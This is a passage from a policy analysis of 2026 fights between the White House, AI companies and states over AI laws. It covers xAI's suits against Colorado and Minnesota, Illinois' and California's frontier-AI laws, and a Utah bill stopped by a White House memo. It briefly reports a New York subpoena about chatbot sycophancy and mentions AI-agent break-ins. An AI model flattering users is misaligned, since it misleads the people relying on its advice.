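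The federal challenge still probably hastened a rewrite that Colorado wanted anyway. Legislators had failed to agree for two years, and the prospect of defending an unpopular law against both xAI and the United States made doing nothing less attractive. The White House has a stronger claim to credit for the pause in enforcement, although Weiser agreed to that too.

### xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban

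Minnesota's House passed the ban 132 to 1 and its Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026. xAI sued Attorney General Ellison on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect.

xAI said its own rules already forbade users to make nude deepfakes of people without their consent. Its objection was to liability for whatever users managed to create, whether or not the company knew or intended it, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The company said it would have to limit its service in Minnesota. Users there would lose satirical images and restored or animated family photographs, it said in a passage that appears in MPR News' *Politics and Election News* (2026).

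This plan weakens any argument that the ban affects people in other states, but it supports the free speech claim, because Minnesotans would lose lawful images along with the abusive ones.

#### Ellison's defense

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 14 August, first points out that xAI waited nearly three months after Walz signed the ban before suing. Courts normally grant a preliminary injunction only to prevent irreparable harm, and a company that expected such harm would probably sue sooner. Ellison also argued that xAI faced only financial losses, which would be small because it could adjust its tool.

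On the First Amendment, he argued that any right to create the images belonged to xAI's users, not xAI. This is one of his weaker points, because the Supreme Court has allowed booksellers to defend their customers' right to read, and the ban's penalties would fall on xAI directly. His stronger argument concerned how much xAI had to prove. The company wanted the whole ban struck down, so it had to show that the ban's unconstitutional applications outweighed the constitutional ones. A few sympathetic examples, such as satire or a family photograph, might not be enough.

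The brief also describes the harm that led Minnesota to pass the ban. Three women told legislators in February that a trusted friend had used AI to make sexual images of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said the man had done the same to more than 80 other women, and that in her case he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. RAINN, an organization that fights sexual violence, told legislators about a tool that a prominent social media site had launched. Researchers estimated that users made about 3 million realistic sexualized images with it in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

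The Justice Department filed its statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the hearing. According to Gizmodo, the narrower federal rules it cited included the 48-hour deadline for removing reported images. Evidence in Ellison's brief, filed four days earlier, suggests that removal may not be enough. A man had posted fake images of one woman on pornography sites, where they drew hundreds of thousands of views. She did not know about them for more than seven months, so she could not have reported them during that time. The department could reply that a narrower ban would also have prevented those images, since she never consented to them.

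#### The rulings

Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to suspend the ban before it took effect. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. He thought the public interest favored the state "steeply," according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the lawsuit-tracking website AI Challenge Watch. He wrote that Minnesota had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" but called the constitutional issues complex, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on those issues.

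xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, granted the company an injunction for the duration of the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Ellison's office said it "respectfully but strongly" disagreed and would keep defending the law.

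The injunction is a serious setback for Minnesota. Judges consider a company's chance of winning before they grant one, so the appeals court probably saw merit in xAI's case. The court gave no reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded it or whether the Justice Department's filing, which took no position on the injunction, made any difference. The court has not yet decided the appeal.

News reports describe the whole ban as on hold, though the injunction may have a narrower effect. xAI had asked Frank only to stop enforcement against the company, and Ellison is the only defendant. An order against an attorney general does not ordinarily prevent private people from suing, and Minnesota's ban lets the people in the images sue. Ellison has also moved to dismiss xAI's lawsuit, arguing that the company cannot sue on its users' behalf, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude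 deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

| | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| xAI sued | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Federal role | Party to the case since 24 April | Statement of interest on 18 August; not a party |
| Federal argument | The 2024 act violates equal protection | The ban is broader than federal law |
| Attorney general's response | Agreed to pause enforcement | Opposed every request to suspend the ban |
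| Latest known position | Case paused; no injunction request by 16 November | Injunction in force since 2 October; appeal pending |

Ellison had to defend a popular ban that was about to take effect, while Weiser had to defend an act that he, the governor and many legislators already wanted to change. Their different responses are therefore weak evidence of whether federal pressure makes state officials back down.

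### The promise to spare child safety laws

Ellison has presented the ban as protecting "most especially our children," which makes the Minnesota filing even harder to reconcile with the White House's June assurance about child safety laws. He says in his brief that a national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children had received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material through June 2025.

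The department did not have to file anything, and its criticism supported xAI's main argument, that the ban is too broad. Federal officials could still reply that they kept their word, since the department did not ask the judge to block the ban.

A better defense for the administration is that Minnesota's ban also protects adults. A ban only on nudifying pictures of children would have avoided most of the objections about consent, because federal law prohibits sexual images of children regardless of consent.

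But Minnesota put both groups in one statute, so an order that stops the attorney general from enforcing it also weakens the protection for children. A state that wants to rely on the White House's assurance would be safer with a separate law for minors, though even a separate law would not guarantee safety, because the assurance does not bind the Justice Department.

### Has the federal government sued a state itself?

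The Justice Department is known to have filed in two disputes over state AI laws, one in Colorado and one in Minnesota, both after xAI sued. Bloomberg Government called the Colorado filing the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation. The Minnesota filing did not make the government a party to the case. The department was not known to have brought its own lawsuit against a state AI law by early December 2026, nearly a year after Trump ordered the creation of a unit to bring such suits.

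The department sues states directly in other fields. In May 2026 the United States sued Minnesota over its ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That ban was due to take effect on 1 August, the same day as the nudify ban. Ellison cites the case in his brief to show that other challengers had sued in good time. The case also shows that the department could have sued Minnesota over AI without waiting for xAI.

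Joining a private lawsuit has advantages for the federal government over filing its own. A company that a state can fine has an obvious right to sue, whereas the United States would first have to show that its own interests are at stake. In Colorado, the government's right to intervene depended on xAI having made an equal protection claim.

The drawback is that private companies choose which laws to challenge, and they may sue over the laws that cost them the most, which may not be the ones the White House most wants to remove. The department is not known to have filed anything in xAI's case against California's training data law. Cooper and colleagues expected the Colorado intervention to encourage other companies to sue, because companies now know the federal government may support them.

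### Letters and comments to federal agencies

Attorneys general in other states have not faced a federal lawsuit, so they have addressed the agencies that the December 2025 order directed to act. That month, 23 of them wrote to the FCC to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws, although the FCC had not yet proposed anything.

In July, 21 attorneys general filed a comment opposing the FTC's draft policy statement, a more definite proposal than they had faced before. A comment cannot stop an agency, but it gives the states a public record to use if the FTC later relies on the statement in court. The group that wrote to Congress on 24 September went further and asked for a law protecting the states' powers.

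### Investigating and enforcing under state law

On 12 June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI. New York's Letitia James sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. It covered advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, consumer and health data, minors and older people, and company policies, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). James also asked about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. OpenAI said it took the coalition's concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

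The White House was negotiating with Congress at the time over a law that would preempt some state AI laws. In return, the White House would support other technology bills, including one on children's online safety. No text of the preemption law was public, so nobody could tell whether an investigation like this one could continue under it.

Tech Times distinguishes sycophancy from other subjects in the subpoena. Misleading advertising and the misuse of health data are ordinary consumer protection matters, and the White House's framework would let states keep enforcing general laws against them. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it results from how a company trains its model, and the White House wants to keep states out of AI development. If Congress barred states from regulating model design, OpenAI might refuse to answer the part of the subpoena on sycophancy. James could argue that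 a company deceives its customers when it sells them a flattering model as a reliable adviser, if Congress protected every general consumer law.

Investigating AI companies under general consumer law helps attorneys general while the federal threat lasts, because it gives the Justice Department no AI statute to challenge. The state applies the same rule to a chatbot that it applies to a car dealer. A company could still object to a particular demand or penalty, but winning would probably not overturn the law itself.

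New York is also preparing to enforce its AI-specific laws. On 17 November, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. It will also give technical help to the office's other investigations and help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and the distribution of intimate images. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run the unit.

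Fox-Sowell incorrectly describes the December 2025 order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. New York's unit gives the state specialist staff from the day the RAISE Act takes effect. Their experience could help the state explain to a judge what the law requires in practice and how much compliance costs, but the unit would not protect the law from a federal lawsuit.

Shortages of money and staff may limit some states more than federal threats do. A November survey by an association of state technology officials found that 56 percent of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to Fox-Sowell. These officials mostly oversee their governments' own use of AI, so the figures are only indirect evidence about attorneys general.

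### Republican attorneys general

When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed it. Fewer Republicans have joined the opposition in later disputes over preemption, and the September 2026 letter had only one known Republican signatory.

Republicans have been more willing to confront AI companies, as the August letter to OpenAI and the court action by Florida's Republican attorney general show. Florida's demand for outside guardrails would interfere with AI model development more directly than Colorado's 2024 act, which dealt mainly with how companies used AI in decisions about people. The demand is also hard to reconcile with the White House's view that states should not regulate AI development.

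No Republican attorney general is known to have publicly supported either the Justice Department or the states in the Colorado and Minnesota cases, and the Colorado docket lists no filing by another state on either side. The department has so far opposed only laws in states with Democratic attorneys general, so Republican attorneys general have not yet had to choose between the White House and their own state's AI law.

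## How did governors and state legislators respond?

The Democratic governors of California, New York and Illinois signed new AI laws after Trump issued the December 2025 order. Republicans were divided. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said an executive order could not preempt state law, but the speaker of Florida's House sided with the White House and blocked DeSantis's AI bill. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier developers died after the White House told legislators it opposed the bill.

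White House pressure had its clearest effect in Republican states, even though the Justice Department has opposed only Colorado's and Minnesota's laws in court. Party loyalty probably did more to stop bills than the threat of a lawsuit.

### Officials who defied the threat

On 8 December 2025, in reply to Trump's announcement that an executive order was coming, DeSantis posted that such an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," according to Capitol Fax's *Illinois legislator vows that state won't be bullied by Trump executive order* (2025). He added that Congress could "theoretically" preempt states by passing a law. He was right about the law. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that other Republican governors were also unhappy.

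At the signing on 11 December, Trump complained that companies could not seek approvals from California, New York and places "like Illinois with Pritzker, who's a totally unreasonable person," as quoted in The Center Square's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker 'totally unreasonable'* (2025). The order names only Colorado, but the remark suggests which other states he had in mind. According to the Illinois radio station WJPF, Governor JB Pritzker's office called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach," and said he and the state's attorney general were reviewing their next steps.

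Illinois legislators promised to keep enforcing the state's AI laws, which include a ban on therapists using AI to counsel patients. State senator Mary Edly-Allen blamed the order on the influence of technology leaders such as Sacks. Six months later she was still dismissing it. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*.

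Politicians in states that voted against Trump risk very little by making such statements. The laws these officials went on to pass are better evidence of whether the threat worried them.

#### New York and Illinois follow California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when the main federal threat to state AI laws was a moratorium proposed in Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump signed his order, once legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53 and removed a ban on companies releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the leading technology states while the federal government failed to act.

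Hochul weakened the bill but still defied the White House. Fear of the order probably doesn't explain her changes, because she modeled them on SB 53, a law the White House had attacked in its leaked draft.

Illinois legislators voted on SB 315 in 2026, when the order was already in force. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Most Republicans in the legislature therefore supported the kind of law their party's president wanted to stop. The administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden.

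Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, responding more to federal inaction than to the threat of lawsuits. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said, blaming their failure on special interests that profit from an unregulated industry. Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, said Illinois was "not willing to wait for Congress to act."

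OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety. But she also said that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel." A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about compliance without national standards to guide them.

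Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its maximum penalties match New York's, and its published safety frameworks follow California's, but the annual outside audit is new. Large developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Congress has another year to act before the heaviest duties begin.

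Illinois also prepared for a federal standard. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, explains that a developer can choose to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's own rules, but a developer that does so violates Illinois law if it fails to meet that standard. Including this option suggests that legislators were not only trying to fight Washington.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a common standard or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national compliance standard in practice. Levi and colleagues say Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork." A developer could probably write one safety framework for all three states, but it would have to track different reporting deadlines and pay for an audit that only Illinois requires. Dougherty reports that legislators estimate the three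 states have about 20 percent of the country's population and 40 percent of its AI market. If they are right, few large developers could realistically avoid these states.

Wilson Sonsini thought in July that SB 315 was more burdensome than the administration seemed to want, but that it was far from clear the federal government would challenge it. No such challenge is known to have followed.

#### Newsom's decisions in the fall of 2026

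California's Gavin Newsom also kept signing AI laws while complaining that the federal government was regulating AI too little. His statements in September 2026 addressed that inaction and, at the end of the month, the White House's accord with AI companies.

On 9 September he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors. AB 1405 gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set up its registry, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would fragment AI regulation by creating a separate Californian system before national and international standards were ready. The White House has made a similar complaint.

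Newsom said that day that the federal government "must step forward with robust, national regulations," according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). He and the White House both want a national standard, but he wants a strict one and is unwilling to stop legislating until it exists.

The next day Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to propose stronger safety laws (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He wanted recommendations on outside evaluations, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models, although he had vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024. Kuang attributes his change of mind to public alarm over the recent break-ins by AI agents.

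On 30 September Newsom signed another group of AI bills. They included SB 947, which stops employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline workers, and bills on workplace surveillance, health care and deepfakes. He vetoed two bills that would have protected health care workers. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had pressed him to sign nine AI bills and that he signed seven. They had told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president in 2028.

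In a video, Newsom used an expletive to dismiss the voluntary accord the White House had announced the day before (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). He also mocked Trump's order renaming AI by signing one that requires California's agencies to keep calling it "artificial intelligence." *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) quotes him as saying that super intelligence was "clearly not coming from the White House."

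Newsom's last day to sign or veto legislation before he leaves office in January was 30 September, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He did not rule out calling legislators back for a special session, saying the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership."

The Governor of California released the agencies' proposals on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agencies recommend that the state set minimum safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. Under the proposals, California could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom accused Trump of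 leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

These powers would be much easier for the federal government to challenge than SB 53's disclosure rules. A limit on how companies use AI to build new models would directly regulate AI development, which the White House does not want states to regulate. Such a limit would also be hard to confine to California. The proposals are only recommendations, and unless legislators act before January, Newsom's successor will decide whether to sign any bill based on them.

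California moved toward stricter regulation in the year after the order. Newsom had a political reason to ignore the threat. He may want the Democratic presidential nomination, and a lawsuit from Trump's Justice Department could help him more than it hurt him.

### Legislators who narrowed their bills

Many state legislators wrote narrower AI bills in 2026, but mostly in response to their own governors. Levy reports that legislators moved away from wide-ranging measures, such as bills holding developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed such measures or stopped them in other ways. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, similarly pressed legislators to weaken the state's 2024 act.

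Newsom vetoed several technology bills in the fall of 2025, before Trump signed the order. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) lists six vetoes of major technology bills, while MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* lists three because it covers only AI. One of the vetoed bills, the original No Robo Bosses Act, would have made employers warn workers in advance about any AI system that could affect their working conditions. Newsom thought this requirement was too broad.

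Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, brought the bill back in 2026 as SB 947. Maxwell reports that he removed the advance warning and dropped protections for gig workers, which Uber and Lyft had opposed. From July 2027, if a warehouse's software recommends firing an employee for working too slowly, a manager will have to review the recommendation and check it against other evidence, such as the employee's work or personnel records. If the employer then fires the worker mainly because of the software, it must say so in writing, describe the data the software used and name someone who can explain the decision. These rules would not cover a ride-hailing driver whose account an algorithm closes.

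McNerney changed the bill in response to Newsom's veto and the ride-hailing companies' opposition, so the changes are not evidence that he feared a federal lawsuit. The new version still requires disclosures, and the Commerce Department was supposed to look for disclosure requirements when it listed onerous laws.

The White House may have had more influence over which subjects legislators chose. Levy lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that passed laws on AI chatbots in 2026. Republicans control the legislatures in three of them. Connecticut's law bars companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they program the chatbots not to encourage self-destructive behavior and give parents tools to manage their children's use. Child safety is one of the subjects the White House said it would spare, so cautious legislators had a reason to prefer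 it. But parents were also worried about chatbots, and legislators might have written the same bills even if Trump had never signed the order.

### The Utah bill that died after a White House memo

The best evidence that the White House deterred a state comes from Utah, where Republican Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored House Bill 286 on AI transparency. In a TikTok video in December 2025, Fiefia had already said that month's order "goes too far," according to Roll Call. He supported a national framework but wanted it to come from Congress, and said that "until that happens, states should be allowed to protect their people."

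His bill was similar to the California and New York laws. It would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans, assess their models' risks, and report certain incidents to the state. A House committee approved the bill in late January 2026.

In February, the White House office that handles relations with state governments sent legislators a memo calling the bill "unfixable." The memo was no more than a page long, gave no legal reasons, and proposed no changes, so Fiefia had nothing to negotiate over.

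The bill was dead by the first week of March. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it," according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. The memo arrived in the middle of Utah's 45-day annual legislative session, which made it hard for the bill to recover.

The memo probably stopped the bill, or at least gave doubtful Republicans an easy reason to drop it. The bill was moving forward when the White House openly opposed it, and it then made no further progress. However, McKay wanted the bill to pass, so she had a motive to blame an outsider for its defeat. Committee approval is an early step, and many bills that get that far still fail. Levy says only that progress "stalled" after the memo, and no legislator is on record as having changed sides because of it.

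The White House stopped a frontier safety bill in Utah in a few weeks with a one-page memo. It relied on Utah Republicans' reluctance to oppose a president from their own party. The threat of a lawsuit was not what made the memo work, since the Justice Department could not have sued over a bill that had not become law. The department has yet to challenge any frontier safety law in court.

The memo also fits poorly with the White House's promise to spare child safety laws, since Fiefia's bill included child protection plans. The White House opposed the whole bill when it could have asked him to keep those plans and drop the rest.

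Despite the pressure, Utah in 2026 required AI developers to embed data in digital content so that people can tell whether AI created or altered it. Fiefia's bill never reached Governor Spencer Cox, so he did not have to choose between its supporters and the White House.

Fiefia was not the only Republican to object to the White House's methods. In early March, 50 Republican state legislators, a small share of the several thousand nationwide, wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing lawmakers in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI safety bills. They called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles." Supporters of the Utah bill also put up billboards attacking Sacks.

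### Officials who waited or supported federal control

Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, went further than Utah's legislators and publicly supported federal control. In the same week as the letter, Florida's Senate passed an AI "Bill of Rights" that DeSantis wanted. The bill would have let parents control their children's access to companion chatbots and made companies tell customers when they were dealing with AI. Perez told reporters he would not bring it to a vote because he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

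DeSantis rejected this reasoning, pointing out that the federal government was not acting. He had a good argument, since much of the bill was about child safety, which the White House had said it would leave to the states. Perez was therefore more deferential than the order required. He may also have had other motives, because he and DeSantis had been feuding over unrelated matters since 2025. There is no known White House memo against the Florida bill.

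In Ohio, Republican Representative Thad Claggett, who had signed the letter to Trump, was rewriting a bill that would stop the law from treating AI systems as persons. He told Axios that he would eventually ask the White House for its views, but only once the bill was ready, and that he and his colleagues would "continue to work." His plan looks more like ordinary consultation than retreat, though Axios presents Ohio as part of a wider story about Republicans who fear angering the White House. Governor Mike DeWine had nothing to sign or veto because the bill was unfinished.

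Texas is the best example of legislators waiting. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, told Roll Call in February that lawmakers there wanted to "pause and wait and see what happens with the executive order." Waiting was easy because the Texas legislature has no regular session in even-numbered years. The session that starts in January 2027 will be a better test of whether lawmakers are willing to wait.

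Dunmoyer also described "a lot of disappointment" in Texas, which had already passed an AI law that conservatives liked. He worried that the state might have to choose between that law and rural broadband. The federal government has approved $1.27 billion in BEAD money for Texas, but the December 2025 order threatens only leftover BEAD money, so Texas should not have to give up new connections to keep its law. Legislators who believe the whole grant is at risk may be more cautious than the order warrants.

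Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, thought Texas had little to fear. He expected the administration to use funding threats mainly against Democratic states and to settle any disagreement with Texas by talking. If he is right, Republican legislators have a strong incentive to consult the White House early and avoid a public fight.

Few officials in Democratic states seem to have waited to act. Loren Furman, the head of Colorado's Chamber of Commerce, said in February that she had not seen "a lot of attention paid" to the order in the state. Teri Olle, whose advocacy group supported SB 53, called the order a "harassment scheme" and saw technology executives as a bigger obstacle in California. She said they had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political groups that try to defeat candidates.

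Waiting for Congress also looked less attractive as the year went on. By June, leading members of both parties had harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft, according to Levy.

### What bill counts can show about deterrence

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members come from industry, universities and civic groups. Levy quoted her in June, when several legislatures still had months of work ahead. Levy's report gives no totals, and no full national count of AI laws enacted in 2026 has been found.

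| Measure | Total | Source | Counting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Leaked draft of the December 2025 order | All AI bills in state legislatures; no criteria given |
| Laws enacted, 2025 | More than 70, in 27 states | Transparency Coalition, in The Markup | State AI laws; no criteria given |
| Laws enacted, 2025 | 145 | The Next Web | "AI-related" laws, apparently a broader category |
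| Bills introduced, 2026 | More than in 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum, in Levy | Comparison made in June; no totals given |
| Bills signed in California, September 2026 | 35 | Lau and colleagues | All technology bills, not only AI |

One total for laws enacted in 2025 is about twice the other, so comparing one group's 2025 count with another group's 2026 count could easily show a false rise or fall. Measuring the change properly requires counts from a single group that used the same definition in both years.

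The rise in introduced bills rules out the possibility that the order frightened most legislators away from AI. Some legislators may have written their bills before Trump signed the order in December, but they still chose to go ahead.

The order may have had an effect despite the rise, because legislators had more reason to act on AI in 2026 than in 2025 and might have introduced even more bills without it. Public opinion also pushed them to act. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

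A total can also hide a change in the kinds of bills legislators write. Suppose they introduce 1,000 AI bills in one year, of which 50 would regulate frontier developers, and 1,200 the next year, of which ten would. Someone who looked only at the total would see a 20 percent rise and conclude that the threat had failed, even though the number of bills the White House most dislikes had fallen by 80 percent.

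A tally of introduced bills counts those that legislators weakened beforehand the same as strong ones, and omits bills that nobody introduced. The Utah bill would add one to the 2026 tally, just as it would have without White House interference. A tally of enacted laws would exclude it, along with every bill that failed for ordinary reasons.

Legislative calendars also make counts of enacted laws hard to compare across years. The Markup lists Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas as the states that enacted the most AI laws in 2025 after California. Texas and Montana hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and Arkansas mostly limits its even-year session to the budget. All three would probably enact fewer AI laws in 2026 even if the White House had welcomed state regulation.

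Illinois and Utah considered similar bills on frontier AI developers within a few months of each other. Illinois passed its bill almost unanimously and Utah dropped its own, even though a federal lawsuit would have been at least as plausible against Illinois, which added compulsory audits. Republicans control Utah's legislature, and the White House is known to have sent a memo only to Utah. Either fact could explain the different outcomes, and two states are too few to separate the explanations, but neither depends on the strength of the federal government's legal case.

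## Do regional differences justify different state AI rules?

Regional differences are a good reason for states to set their own rules on data centers, and a fair one for rules on AI in insurance. They do little to justify separate rules on catastrophic risk, since a model that could help someone build a weapon is as dangerous in Ohio as in California. The states' better argument for those rules is that Congress has not acted. That argument would be much weaker if Congress passed a strong law. Members of both parties proposed national rules in 2026, and the proposals differ most over whether states could still set stricter ones.

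### Who makes the regional argument?

Jacobs wrote that "regional nuances" are essential, attributing the claim to "state officials and local experts" without naming any. No named official is known to have put it that way.

Two Massachusetts legislators come closest to arguing that regional differences justify different state AI rules. In June 2026, state senator Michael Moore and state representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier took their concerns to Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was co-writing a federal AI bill. At the time, a boom in data center construction was straining energy supplies in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A strained power supply is a local problem, but Moore, along with legislators from around the country, warned specifically that a federal framework could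 gut Massachusetts' consumer protections, including its data privacy laws. That concern would apply even if Massachusetts faced the same risks as everywhere else.

Other officials, including Doug Fiefia of Utah and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, have talked more about Congress's delay than about geography. On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress demanding that it remove preemption from Trahan's plan. Axios reports that they warned a freeze on state laws would severely limit them while AI was advancing quickly. Their letter is much better evidence of Republican support for state AI laws than the September letter from the attorneys general, which had only one known Republican signatory.

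Republican states also stood to lose AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported in March that the White House's framework put the administration in conflict with red and blue states that had restricted AI.

### Four arguments for state rules

Jacobs' phrase covers several different arguments, and a national law would answer some of them but not others.

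#### Local harms and industries

Some AI problems are concentrated in places with a particular industry or resource. Tennessee, whose economy depends partly on Nashville's music business, passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate people's voices without permission. Legislators who know that business are likely to notice such a problem early and understand what musicians need.

But a fake song can reach listeners everywhere, so a singer in Nevada or any other state faces about the same risk of losing income to one as a singer in Nashville. Tennessee has more musicians, which helps explain why it acted.

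States can reply that laws reflect values as well as risks, as California's pork law did. Two states may face the same risk from hiring software but disagree about how much cost to accept to reduce it. This argument is strongest for rules whose costs fall mainly on people in the state that adopted them.

#### Speed

Congress had still not passed a general AI law by early December 2026. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objected in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that preemption would leave oversight to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections." Meanwhile, states were writing rules on chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risk, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

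States that act quickly can also pass flawed laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect, so companies spent two years preparing for duties that never applied.

Colorado's failure also supports the states' side, because the state could correct its own mistake without subjecting the other 49 to it. Congress might take much longer to fix a bad national law. Speed justifies state laws only while federal law is missing or out of date, but AI changes so fast that a federal law could be out of date soon after it passed.

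#### Experiment

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying policies without risk to the rest of the country. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed a requirement for outside audits of frontier AI developers, and a federal draft built on it within weeks. IAPP's *A view from DC* said the timing was probably no coincidence.

Illinois' audits do not begin until 2028, which weakens the example because Congress would be copying an untested proposal. States can supply Congress with ideas, but they have produced very little evidence about which ones work.

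The effects of frontier safety laws are also hard to compare across states, because a developer will probably use one safety framework everywhere. Nevada, which has no such law, would then get the same framework as California, and researchers would have no unaffected state to use as a comparison. Rules for deployers are easier to study. From 2027, researchers could check whether Colorado lenders that must offer a human review reverse more rejections than lenders in neighboring states, if someone collects the data.

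#### Accountability

Residents can reach state officials more easily than members of Congress. Minnesota's nudify ban became law about three months after victims of fake images spoke to legislators. If Minnesotans decide that the ban goes too far, they can vote out the people who passed it.

A California law that changes a chatbot nationwide affects Texans, who have no vote in California. This is a serious objection to such laws, but it matters much less for disclosure rules, since Texans lose nothing when a company publishes a safety report.

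State officials can also act when federal officials will not. A law that only the US Attorney General can enforce is of little use under an administration that prefers not to enforce it. But states could enforce a federal law too, so this is a better argument for giving them enforcement powers than for having 50 sets of rules.

### Testing the arguments on three cases

#### Where data centers go

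Data centers are the clearest example of a regional difference. They use land, water and large amounts of electricity in one place, so a county with spare power may reasonably welcome a project that a county short of water and electricity would refuse. Local officials know these conditions better than Congress does, and the residents who vote for them live with most of the drawbacks.

The region affected by a data center may be larger than a state. Massachusetts shares a power grid with the rest of New England, so a large data center in Connecticut can strain the electricity supply in Massachusetts. Massachusetts cannot prevent that by changing its own zoning rules, so it may need a regional or federal arrangement.

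The case for local control of data centers is strong, but it does little to resolve the dispute with Washington, because the White House has already said it would leave data center zoning to the states. Officials who cite data centers, their best example, to defend state laws on AI models are applying an argument about zoning to a different kind of rule.

#### Automated decisions in insurance and hiring

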